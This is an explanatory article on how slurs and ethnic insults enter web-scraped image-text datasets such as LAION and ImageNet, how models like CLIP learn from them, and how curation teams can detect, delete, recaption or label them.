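# Removing slurs and ethnic insults from image-text training data

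## Image-text training data and how slurs get into it

An image-text pair is an image and its caption, used together as one training example. Researchers gather these pairs from the web to train models that match pictures with words, describe pictures, or generate pictures from written requests. The best-known open collection is LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs. That is too many captions for anyone to read, since one person reading a caption every second would need about 185 years.

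Some of the captions contain slurs, words that insult people for belonging to a group. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) found racist and ethnic slurs in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, along with pornography and images of rape. How hard such pairs are to find and what harm they can do depend on where the captions come from and what a model learns from them.

### From web page to dataset

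Most of the large open datasets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION built its dataset from these pages. In a web page's code, an image's IMG tag holds its address and often alt-text, which stands in for the image when a browser cannot show it. LAION's software extracted the IMG tags that had alt-text from Common Crawl's files, guessed the language of each text and downloaded the images. It dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, and then pairs whose text did not seem to fit the image. This last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

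LAION published a table of metadata with one row per image-text pair. Each row gives the image's address, caption and size, a score for how well the text matches the image, and scores for watermarks and "NSFW" (not safe for work, mostly sexual) content. Users download the images themselves.

None of the removal steps looked for insulting words, partly as a matter of policy. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged potentially offensive pairs but left them in so that each user could decide whether to use them, and they advised against using the data in deployed products without carefully examining the resulting models. But their tags came from detectors for sexual and otherwise inappropriate imagery, and an ordinary portrait with a slur for a caption contains little that such detectors would flag.

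Stricter collection is possible, but it produces a smaller dataset. Google's Conceptual Captions also started from alt-text, but its makers cleaned the text aggressively, including with profanity detection, and ended up with about 3.3 million pairs, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). For ALIGN, a later Google model, Jia, Yang and colleagues relaxed most of that cleaning and got 1.8 billion pairs, as they report in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021). Their remaining text rules concern length and frequency, so they don't filter out slurs that are common on the web. They removed alt-text that was shared by more than ten images, was shorter than three words or longer than twenty, or contained any term outside the 100 million most frequent words and word pairs.

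Jia and colleagues argue that scale makes up for noisy captions, and their results support this for recognizing and retrieving images. Birhane and colleagues object to treating bad captions as noise that correct ones will average out. Their objection seems right for slurs. Random caption errors don't bias the model in any particular direction, but a slur repeatedly appears with pictures of the same people, and more data of that kind strengthens the association.

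### What alt-text is for, and what it contains

Alt-text is mainly for people who cannot see the image, such as blind visitors whose screen readers speak it aloud. Search engines also use it, according to *alt techniques*, a draft guide from the web standards body W3C. Alt-text should be a short description that can replace the picture.

Much alt-text is missing or doesn't describe the image. The accessibility group WebAIM (2025) checked the home pages of the million most popular websites and found that 18.5% of the images had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image", "blank" or a file name. Little has changed since. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found that more than one in four images had missing, questionable or repetitive alt-text. A small random sample of ALIGN's training data includes both a usable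 description, "motorcycle front wheel", and text that doesn't describe an image, "thumbnail for version as of 21".

Automated checks can spot alt-text that is just a file name, but they are much worse at spotting alt-text written for a purpose other than describing the image. Site owners often write alt-text to rank higher in search results, so they fill it with words they expect people to search for. Birhane and colleagues found a category of harmless images whose captions described the picture but also included offensive tags. Other slurs presumably appear because the page's author meant the insult or was quoting a book title or a historical sign. The dataset keeps only the caption and the address, not the page that would show why the slur was there.

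Developers have responded to poor alt-text by having models write new captions. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, started from 2.9 billion pairs, most of them with alt-text, kept 103.8 million, and captioned the images with four models. This helps with slurs only where the new captions replace the old ones. MOSS-Image, an image generator from October 2026, was still trained on the original caption 20% of the time when both kinds existed, according to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). Its sources include Re-LAION-5B, the current edition of LAION-5B. The safety revision behind that edition removed 2,236 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse and left about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), but it did not search for slurs. The MOSS-Image team removed duplicates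 and AI-generated pictures but chose not to filter further, reasoning that developers should keep images with unwanted attributes and describe those attributes in the caption. Machine-written captions can also introduce slurs. The MOSS-Image captions include text visible in the picture, so a slur on a protest sign may end up in the new caption even if the original caption had none.

### How a model turns captions into associations

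CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the most important model here because it was trained on this kind of data and is also used to filter it. It converts images and texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar meanings get similar lists. In a simplified example with two numbers instead of the usual hundreds, a photograph of a dog might get (0.8, 0.6), the caption "a dog on grass" (0.6, 0.8) and the caption "a red car" (−0.6, 0.8).

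Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the length of each arrow the lists describe (both lengths are 1 here). The dog caption scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the photograph, and the car caption scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs with a matching exercise. The model receives a batch of N images and their N captions. That allows N × N pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image met one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones at a time. ALIGN learns the same way, and Jia and colleagues write the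 penalty for image *i*, averaged over the batch, as:

−log [ exp(s_ii / σ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / σ) ]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and σ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The penalty is small only when the image's own caption scores well above the others in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images. Jia and colleagues compare the captions to very fine-grained labels. The model is trained to treat whatever a caption contains, including any slur, as the right answer.

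Suppose a thousand photographs of people from one ethnic group have captions with the same slur. For each one, training moves the caption closer to its photograph and farther from the others in the batch, which are mostly pictures of other things. The thousand photographs differ in background, lighting and clothes, but they all show people from the group, so the slur ends up close to those people. Training does not distinguish a word that names a group from a word that insults it. Afterward, a search for the slur returns pictures of the group, and a new picture of someone from the group scores high against the slur.

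OpenAI never published CLIP's training pairs, but some of the search terms used to collect them may well have been slurs. Radford and colleagues looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. They built the list from words frequent in English Wikipedia, among other things, and then added all the remaining entries of WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English that includes ethnic slurs.

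A text-to-image model learns from the same captions differently. In the common design, called a diffusion model, the training software adds random noise to an image, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. When the noise is heavy, the caption is almost the only clue to the image's content, so the model has to learn which shapes, colors and faces go with which words. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. If captions containing a slur accompanied pictures of one group, a prompt containing the slur produces pictures of that group. If many of the training pictures were mocking cartoons, the new pictures will probably be mocking too. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B.

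### The CLIP filter, and why slurs pass it

LAION used a trained CLIP model to cut its 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. The software computes embeddings for each image and its caption, takes their cosine similarity, and keeps the pair if the score reaches a threshold. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, set the threshold at 0.3 after inspecting examples by eye. For LAION-5B, the team used 0.28 for English pairs (LAION-2B-en) and 0.26 for the rest. DataComp, a later project, keeps the best-scoring 30% of its pool, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.281 with the same version of CLIP, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024). These thresholds are far below the 0.96 of the toy example because real CLIP scores are low even for good matches. Birhane and colleagues show several accurate descriptions that score under 0.3.

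The filter is meant to remove captions that are unrelated to their images. It checks only whether the text fits the image, not whether the caption is acceptable, and it relies on associations that CLIP learned from its own web data, some of which are offensive. In OpenAI's own tests, which Birhane and colleagues cite, CLIP put roughly 14% of the test images of Black people into demeaning categories, including names of apes.

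Birhane and colleagues tested the filter on a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one calling Collins a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3 would therefore keep the sexist caption and discard the accurate one. For an official portrait of Barack Obama, a plain factual caption scored below 0.3 and one repeating the conspiracy theory about his birthplace scored above it. The researchers wrote these captions themselves, so the tests show that the filter can score an insulting caption higher than an accurate one, but not how often this happens. Neither insulting caption contains a slur. Lowering the threshold to about 0.28 would admit the accurate astronaut caption but would not remove the sexist one.

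The mechanism is, if anything, more direct for slurs. If CLIP has learned to place a slur near pictures of the group it targets, a pair that combines the two scores as a good match, and the filter keeps it. The filter does discard some captions with slurs, such as search-engine spam attached to a picture of a sofa, but those pairs would probably have taught a later model the least about the group. Hong and colleagues add that OpenAI declares any deployed use of CLIP out of scope in its documentation, and that the filter discards material about some groups at higher rates than others.

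### Precision and recall

Any filter that looks for slurs wrongly flags some items and misses some slurs. Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly slurs, measures the first kind of mistake. Recall, the share of slurs that the filter flags, measures the second. Suppose 100 of 10,000 captions contain a slur, and a filter flags 80 captions, 60 of which contain one. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

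High precision is hard to achieve when slurs are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one caption in 10,000 in LAION-2B-en contains a slur, and that a filter catches all of these but also wrongly flags one clean caption in 1,000. Among 2.32 billion captions, it would find 232,000 with slurs and flag about 2.3 million harmless ones. Its precision would be about 9%, even though it classifies 99.9% of captions correctly. Precision should therefore be measured on captions as they occur in the dataset, because the same filter would have a precision of about 99.9% on a test set in which half the captions contain slurs.

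### Slurs and their neighbors

Counting slurs only works if everyone agrees on what to count, and people use the terms loosely. A slur can target any group. An ethnophaulism is a slur aimed at an ethnic, racial or national group, so the N-word is one but a slur for gay people is not. Both kinds of insult depend on particular words, so a word list can find many of them if it includes those words and the captions spell them as expected.

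Profanity is coarse language that targets no group. Filters for profanity and sexual content are common, but they don't necessarily catch slurs. For example, Birhane and colleagues probed LAION-400M for sexual material by searching captions and web addresses for seven strings, including "porn", "sex" and "xxxx". This was a sensible quick test for sexual material, but it would miss nearly every ethnic slur.

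A statement is hate speech if it attacks, threatens or degrades a group, whatever words it uses. "Send them all back where they came from" does this without a slur or a swear word, while a museum's caption for a segregation-era shop sign may quote a slur without attacking anyone. Telling them apart requires a method that considers the whole text, in practice a classifier, which is a trained model that gives each caption a score.

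A dataset can stereotype a group even when no single caption does. Birhane and colleagues found 34,516 captions in LAION-400M containing "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. For 34% of them, the caption or web address also contained one of the seven strings in their sexual-content test. A slur filter would leave these pairs in, since "Desi" is not an insult. The harm comes from how often the word appears alongside sexual content, and reducing it requires counting how the dataset depicts each group and then changing the mix of pairs.

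## Deciding which terms count and what to do with a match

Before searching the captions, a team needs a written policy on which terms to look for, which uses of them are a problem, and what to do with an image-text pair that contains one. These choices can matter as much as the search method. Two teams with the same software will produce different datasets if one deletes all photographs of historical signs with slurs on them and the other keeps them.

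A social media moderator mainly considers whether a post will hurt its readers. For training data, it is more important to consider what a model would learn from an image-text pair, which is mostly which words go with which pictures. Filtering decisions therefore depend more on the content of the image and less on the author's intent than moderation decisions do.

### Which terms count

The easiest terms to decide on are those that insult a group in nearly every use, such as the N-word. They belong on any list, although even they appear in quotations and book titles.

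Many more terms are insulting only in one sense or one country. "Apple", "banana" and "coconut" are insults for people accused of acting white, but in captions they nearly always mean fruit. "Bimbo" is a racial slur in German and an unrelated word in English. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found many instances of "bitch" in a set of historical newspapers, all referring to female dogs or other animals. Dog breeders still use the word this way, so captions of show dogs probably contain it too.

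A list entry should give the term's language and sense, not just its spelling. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful terms, gives both a neutral and a derogatory sense for its terms. It also counts how often they occur in texts from 1770–1964 and 2001–2024, but the counts combine the senses, so a team can't use them to estimate how often a match will be an insult.

Outdated names for groups differ from slurs in that the people who wrote them often meant no harm. The title of an Aboriginal-run Australian newspaper, for example, once included an abbreviation that Australians began to consider offensive in the 1950s. Archive photographs still have captions from such periods, and a model trained on them may apply the old names to new photographs. It makes sense to catch these terms, but deleting the image-text pairs would also remove historical pictures of the groups, so replacing the caption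 is usually better.

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest terms to decide on. About 15% of the terms in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, are described by their sources as slurs, derogatory or potentially offensive. As *SLAyiNG* notes, it is unclear how many members of a group must object before a use counts as harmful.

Asking members of the group doesn't produce a clear answer either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 annotators judge 300 posts containing the N-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) or the b-word (for women). Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they judged. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the N-word. The annotators were few and came from AI research networks, so other samples may give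 different figures. But agreement this low means that a majority vote would hide real disagreement.

The three words also differ in how acceptable they are in public. Chance and colleagues point to restaurants and a lip balm with the b-word in their names, so ordinary product photographs will contain it, while the N-word remains taboo. A single rule for all reclaimed slurs would work badly for some of them.

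Identity words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish" don't belong on the list, even though hateful captions often contain them. Removing every caption with "Muslim" would remove the wedding photos and family portraits from which a model could learn the word's ordinary meaning. A classifier should be used to find the hateful captions that contain these words.

### Which uses count

A slur can appear in text without being used as an insult. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, which includes quoting it or talking about it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could tell hateful statements from replies that repeat part of the statement to reject it. GPT-4, now an old model, mistook 20% of these replies for hateful uses. Quotation marks would make mentions easier to recognize,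 but people often leave them out online.

*Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) developed a finer scheme for classifying slur use, based on Reddit comments that contained one of three slurs. Of 39,811 comments, 52% used the slur to express contempt. Another 42% quoted it, discussed it, objected to it, recalled hearing it or used it sarcastically. In 5% the word had an unrelated meaning, usually because a slur for transgender people is also short for a car's transmission, and about 1% were reclaimed uses. The researchers deliberately sampled supportive communities as well as hostile ones, so these shares don't describe the web in general, let alone captions.

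Some texts fit several categories. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) adapts the scheme so that annotators can choose more than one, for example when a post both discusses a slur and tells people to stop using it. A simpler option is the web text filter in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which separates safe text, text about a harmful topic, and toxic text.

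All of these schemes need context that captions rarely have. Kurrek and colleagues rechecked 100 comments that annotators had labeled derogatory, all from a parody forum for transgender people. After reading the full threads and the users' histories, neither of which a caption has, they disagreed with 44 of the labels.

Asking what a model would learn avoids some of this difficulty, because the image and caption are often enough to tell. If a photograph shows a segregation-era sign and the caption quotes it, the model learns to connect the slur with signs, and if the photograph shows a hill, it learns to connect the slur with a landscape. But a selfie captioned with a reclaimed slur places the word next to a group member's face, which teaches the same association as a hostile caption would. The caption can therefore be bad training data even when there is nothing wrong with the person's use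 of the word. Replacing it would keep the person in the dataset but discard how they chose to describe themselves.

The table applies this reasoning to invented captions in a dataset for a general-purpose image generator.

| Caption and image | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Lazy [slur] asleep at a bus stop", ordinary photograph | Write a new caption | The slur is aimed at the person shown, but the photograph is harmless |
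| "Greedy [slur] counting his money", cartoon | Delete the pair | The drawing mocks the group too |
| "Shop sign reading 'No [slur]s', 1938", photograph of the sign | Keep, with a label in the metadata | The caption quotes what the image shows |
| "First edition of a 1920s novel, *The [slur]'s Return*", book cover | Keep, with a label in the metadata | It is a historical title, and the picture shows a book |
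| "Sunrise from [slur] Hill", landscape | Keep, with a label in the metadata | It is a place name, and the picture shows no people |
| "Bosch dishwasher, stainless steel", product photograph | Keep | A surname and brand has the same spelling as an old slur for Germans |
| "Oriental girl with a fan, about 1900", portrait | Write a new caption | The name is outdated, and the model could apply it to new pictures |
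| "Proud [slur]s at the parade", group photograph | Write a new caption | The use is probably reclaimed, but it ties the slur to the people shown |
| "Muslim family at a picnic", photograph | Keep | "Muslim" is an identity word |

Some of these decisions are debatable, especially the one about the parade caption. A team building a search engine for a queer history archive might well keep it.

A clear policy also doesn't guarantee that a model can apply it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) asked eight language models and moderation systems to separate reclaimed from derogatory slurs in the 300 posts described above. Agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding definitions of the two uses to the instructions improved four systems and made two worse; the other two couldn't take new instructions. One of the four,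 Google's ShieldGemma, improved mainly because it became more lenient toward both derogatory and reclaimed posts. The audit covered older systems such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. A team should still compare a model's decisions with people's on a sample of its own captions before relying on the model.

### Four things to do with a match

Deleting the image-text pair is simple and removes the association, but it also removes the image and everything harmless in the caption. If the matches are mostly photographs of one group, the model trains on fewer pictures of that group.

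Research on text models suggests that removing slurs may have another drawback. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added increasing amounts of text from the abusive web forum 4chan to clean training data. The added text made the base model more toxic, but up to a point it also made the model less toxic after the researchers steered it away from toxic output, probably because the model had learned more clearly what toxicity is. This is only a weak argument for leaving slurs in image captions, since developers often use CLIP's embeddings directly, without this steering.

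Deleting or replacing only the term keeps the image and the rest of the caption. This works well when the slur is an irrelevant tag after an accurate description, but badly when the whole caption is hostile. Without its slur, the bus-stop caption above still describes the person as lazy. Replacing the slur with the group's ordinary name may be worse, because the model learns to connect laziness with a name that users type far more often. Replacement also falsifies quotations and titles.

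Some evidence from text models suggests that removing small pieces of text can work better than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares the two for medical knowledge. After filtering by token (a word or part of a word), it was easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. But according to the paper, telling a familiar subject from an unfamiliar one is much simpler than telling toxic text from harmless text. The result also doesn't show that removing a slur from a hostile sentence makes the sentence harmless.

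A third option is recaptioning, in which a model generates a new caption from the image. This removes the slur unless it is visible in the image, but it also removes any other information found only in the old caption. For example, if a portrait's caption gives a jazz singer's name, the city and the year along with a slur, the new caption might be "a black-and-white photograph of a woman singing into a microphone", which omits the name, city and year as well as the slur.

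This is why developers still keep some original captions. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the image generator Qwen-Image, trained it on images paired with raw web captions, generated captions, or captions combining the two. The generated captions are more detailed and better organized, but the captioning model can't identify every cartoon character or other branded creation. Raw captions supply these names and the names of plants, and they help the generator handle short prompts.

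Slurs in raw captions can also carry over into combined captions. Qwen's filters for this stage remove raw captions that don't match the image, very long captions, and abnormal ones such as "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image," but none of them checks for slurs. A team that wants the benefits of mixing raw and new captions could keep raw captions in general but drop them from flagged pairs. It should also search the new captions for slurs, because Qwen's instructions, like MOSS-Image's, have the captioning model copy any text visible in the picture.

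Replacing a slur with a polite caption can make a training pair worse when the image itself is racist. If a mocking cartoon of a Chinese man is recaptioned "a drawing of a Chinese man", a generator learns that Chinese men look like the cartoon. The original slur kept some of that association away from the phrase "Chinese man". The new caption has to describe the picture as a racist caricature, or the pair has to be removed.

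The remaining option is to keep the pair and add a warning label. This preserves all the data, but it leaves the slur in place and depends on a person or model using the label. Text models can use such labels in some settings. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the training software inserts a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, and the finished system avoids continuations likely to produce the marker. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar effect with the web address of each text's source. A model trained with these addresses produced less toxic text when it started from Wikipedia's address, and the reduction was larger than for a model trained without them.

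A team can also choose the treatment by severity. Arnett and colleagues score historical texts from 0 to 3 for each of four kinds of discrimination and for violence. In their plan, a language model writes a warning for texts with a total of 4 to 6, and checks and rewrites those with 7 or more. A text with the top score for racism and 0 for everything else also gets only a warning, which seems too mild for text that openly promotes hatred. The annotators deliberately ignored slurs to avoid reacting to particular words, so a team looking for slurs would need a separate search. Arnett and colleagues did not test the plan by training a model on the treated texts.

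### Labeling in museum catalogs

The best-developed case for labeling comes from museums and archives. In *Don't Erase, Inform!* (2025), Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues present a tool that finds offensive terms in catalog records and explains them to readers. Europeana, a website with digital collections from more than 3,200 European institutions, shows these explanations on its item pages.

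The tool's vocabulary has 687 terms: 220 in English, 163 in German, 161 in Dutch, 75 in French and 68 in Italian. Most concern ethnic and religious identity, gender and sexuality, or migration and colonialism. The editors consulted more than 170 sources and held 12 sessions with over 60 members of affected communities and their allies. They worked on each language separately because a word can be offensive in one language and not in another. The English list includes "queer" because it used to be an insult, but the Italian list leaves it out because Italian borrowed the word later, with only a positive meaning.

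Each entry explains why a term is a problem and how to handle it, sometimes with an alternative. The entry for "Caucasian" traces the word to eighteenth-century racial theory, suggests "white" instead, and adds that the term is fine for people from the Caucasus. About a quarter of the terms also have a harmless sense, such as "race" meaning a competition.

The software first splits a record into words. In German and Dutch it also splits compound words, since an offensive term may be part of a longer one. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that plurals match too, and looks for exact matches with the vocabulary. A separate component finds proper names, and the software discards any matches inside them. For example, it ignores the Italian surname Sordo, which means "deaf". If a matched term also has a harmless sense, a language model receives the vocabulary's explanation and the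 record's text, and classifies the use as contentious or not.

To test the tool, the researchers collected about 3,700 texts that covered the whole vocabulary. A group of 145 experts, museum professionals and community members voted on more than 3,000 matches. Word matching alone had a precision of 0.70. Discarding proper names raised it to 0.71, and then adding the language model raised it to 0.87. The best of seven language models reached 0.88 overall. With Llama 3.1, one of the seven, precision was 0.97 in French and Italian but 0.76 in Dutch. Dutch has many ambiguous terms, and the models handled it less well.

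Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many offensive terms the tool misses. They also gave rare terms more weight than they have in real records, so precision in everyday use may differ from these figures.

The language model cut the tool's speed on one graphics card from about 15,000 characters a second to about 800. If captions average 60 characters, scanning LAION-2B-en on that card would take about three and a half months without the language model and more than five years with it, though a team could divide the work among many cards. The tool has nevertheless processed over 7.9 million catalog records and produced more than 77,000 labels, or about one per hundred records.

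Community members said that explaining terms, instead of masking or replacing them, preserves the historical record, acknowledges past discrimination and recognizes the people who resisted it. The researchers add that the right alternative depends on context, so automatic replacement would introduce mistakes. They also worry that too many false alarms would make readers stop taking the labels seriously. Participants also noted that records often leave things out, such as a same-sex relationship, and that searching for terms can't solve this problem.

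### From human readers to models

The argument about preserving history is weaker for training data. The public sees Europeana's record, so replacing its words changes the available account of an object. A training dataset is a copy, so deleting a pair from it leaves the museum's page unchanged. However, a model trained without images of segregation-era signs will be worse at recognizing them, which is a reason to keep pairs whose images show such things, but not every pair with a slur.

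The explanation is also much less useful to a model like CLIP than to a person, who can keep a slur and a note about it apart. CLIP turns the whole caption into one embedding and handles even simple qualifications badly. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, including its larger versions, gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly the same embedding. In the tests in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), CLIP-like models often did much worse than chance when the right answer contained a negation. One cause is that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation, according to a figure cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026).

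A note such as "do not use this word for people" would therefore probably do little to separate the slur from the people in the picture. It could even do harm, because if thousands of pictures of one group have the same warning in their captions, training will move the warning closer to pictures of that group, just as it does with the slur.

Image generators may do better if they process prompts with a full language model, as Qwen-Image does. A consistent marker in flagged captions might then work as it does in text models, and the software could steer away from that marker when generating an image. But the evidence for such markers comes from text, so a team that wants to rely on them for images should test them first.

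False alarms are also a concern for training data, and they are a reason to label matches rather than delete them. If 13 of every 100 matches are wrong, a museum visitor can see the mistaken labels and ignore them, but someone using a filtered dataset can't see the 13 pictures that were wrongly removed.

Labels therefore make the most sense in the metadata, where developers can read them without the model being trained on them. A label can record the matched term, the kind of use and the suggested treatment, while the training software leaves out the pair or substitutes a new caption. Developers can then check the decisions, reverse mistakes, and choose differently for a history archive than for a public image generator. However, these labels have no protective effect if developers train on the original captions anyway.

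## Removing offensive labels and filtering on metadata

A team can remove many image-text pairs without opening an image, using only the text and numbers stored with it. This is easiest when every label comes from a fixed vocabulary, because a person can read the whole list and remove the slurs. Two older datasets, 80 Million Tiny Images and ImageNet, took their labels from the same dictionary, and both included slurs for about a decade. MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, while ImageNet's curators reviewed their labels and deleted most of the ones that described people.

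### 80 Million Tiny Images

For *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman set out to collect pictures of everything an English noun can name. They took 75,846 non-abstract nouns from WordNet, the database that OpenAI later used for CLIP's search terms, and entered each one into seven image search engines. Over eight months they gathered 97 million images. After they removed single-color images and duplicates within each noun, 79,302,017 images remained, covering 75,062 nouns. They shrank each image to 32 × 32 pixels to save space and labeled it with the noun used to find it.

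WordNet's nouns include slurs. A search for a slur returned pictures that the search engines associated with it, and those pictures were labeled with the slur without anyone checking. Torralba and colleagues knew that many labels didn't fit their images, but they considered the available cleaning methods impractical for so many pictures. Those methods wouldn't have removed the slurs anyway, because they detect images unrelated to the search term and don't check whether the term itself is offensive.

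The slurs stayed in the dataset until Prabhu and Birhane examined its labels in *Large image datasets* (2020). They counted the images under several offensive labels and showed some of those under the N-word. Nearly 2,000 images had that label, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Prabhu and Birhane attribute the problem to the "WordNet effect", in which a dataset that copies WordNet's vocabulary also copies its slurs. They urged the dataset's creators to delete the offensive labels, as ImageNet's curators had already decided to do.

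The creators withdrew the whole dataset instead and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they explained that the dataset was too large to inspect by hand and that the images were so small that people would have trouble recognizing offensive ones.

These are good reasons for not trying to clean the images, but they don't apply to the labels. One person could read all 75,062 nouns in about 104 hours, at five seconds each, and deleting a slur would have deleted every image under it. Some offensive pictures would probably have survived, though, because Torralba and colleagues had not removed duplicates across nouns. A racist cartoon found by searching for a slur could also be in the dataset under "man". Withdrawing the dataset was safer if the aim was to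 remove such pictures as well as the slurs.

### How ImageNet's curators reviewed their labels

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, was central to progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Its makers also searched the web for images of WordNet's nouns, but they paid workers to confirm that each image matched its label. In 2009 they tried to exclude slurs by dropping every WordNet entry whose definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur".

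*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that this filter missed many offensive labels. It relied on WordNet's editors to mark slurs, and they hadn't marked them all. Each WordNet entry is also a set of synonyms, and some of the remaining sets included an offensive one. The workers who checked the images couldn't be relied on to catch these labels, because they were asked only whether a picture matched its label.

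Yang and colleagues, who included some of ImageNet's original makers, therefore reviewed all 2,832 labels for people by hand. Twelve graduate students from four countries gave each label one of three scores:

- 0, "offensive", for labels that are insulting in themselves, such as racial slurs and profanity
- 1, "sensitive", for labels that can hurt if someone applies them wrongly, such as "Asian", "Christian", "transgender" and "thief"
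- 2, "safe", for everything else

The researchers wanted a safe list with no offensive or sensitive labels, so they started every label at a score of 0 and told the students to give a 2 only if they could think of no reason against including the label. Labels with a score of 0 or 1 counted as "unsafe". The students also had to read each definition, since "lightweight" can mean an unimportant person or a wrestler.

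The second criterion was whether a picture can show what the label means. A photograph can't show that someone is a philanthropist, but a search engine still returns pictures for the word, usually the most distinctive ones. For "Bahamian", Yang and colleagues found mostly people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A model trained on such pictures learns a stereotype even though the label is harmless.

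To measure this, the researchers asked online workers how easily they could picture each of the safe labels, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). They discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on 20 labels with obvious answers, and averaged the rest. Labels below 4 counted as "not imageable". The measure is imperfect because a word like "daughter", which scored 5, can be easy to imagine and still impossible to recognize in a photograph.

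| Result of the review | Labels | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but not imageable | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and imageable | 158 | 133,697 |
| All labels for people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The curators proposed removing the first two groups, which total 2,674 labels. Not all of these are slurs. The unsafe group includes "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", and the second group consists of harmless words such as "hobbyist".

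The cleaned edition came out in 2021. ImageNet's official notice (2021) lists 2,702 removed labels, but *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) compares the two editions and reports 2,674 fewer categories and 1,043,587 fewer images. These figures match the table exactly.

### Why this works only with a closed list

Deleting a label works in ImageNet because the labels form a closed list. Deleting a slur from the list removes it at once from every image filed under it. A classifier trained on the cleaned data can't apply the slur to anyone, because it can output only labels from the list. The reviewers also didn't have to separate insults from quotations, since a label is always meant to describe the picture.

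Deleting a category doesn't always remove its images. Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from deleted categories were still in the 2021 edition because they had a second label. Some were harmless, such as pictures of a "songstress" that remained under "singer", but pictures from "cover girl" remained under "G-string". To remove the images too, a team has to delete them by identifier as well as by category.

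Captions can't be reviewed by hand like a closed list of labels, because there are too many to read and a slur can appear anywhere in a caption, in any spelling and in several senses. The broad "unsafe" criterion is also unsuitable for captions. It makes sense to stop a classifier from labeling strangers "Asian" or "Christian", but these identity words don't belong on a list of search terms for captions.

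### What the fields of a LAION record can catch

In a web dataset, a team has to work with the metadata of each image-text pair. The table lists the most useful fields of a LAION record. Software can extract the site from the image's URL, since the record has no separate field for it.

| Field | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | Slurs in the text that the model will learn from | Variant spellings, double meanings and quotations |
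| Image address | Slurs in the names of files and folders | Many file names are just numbers or codes |
| Site | Pairs from known hate sites, even if the captions use coded terms | The image may be stored on a different site from the page |
| Language | Nothing by itself, but it shows which word list to use | Software often misjudges short captions |
| Safety score | Sexual images, some of which have slurs in their captions | An ordinary portrait gets a low score whatever its caption |
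| Image hash | Exact copies of images that someone has already judged | Resizing an image changes its hash, and the hash doesn't cover the caption |

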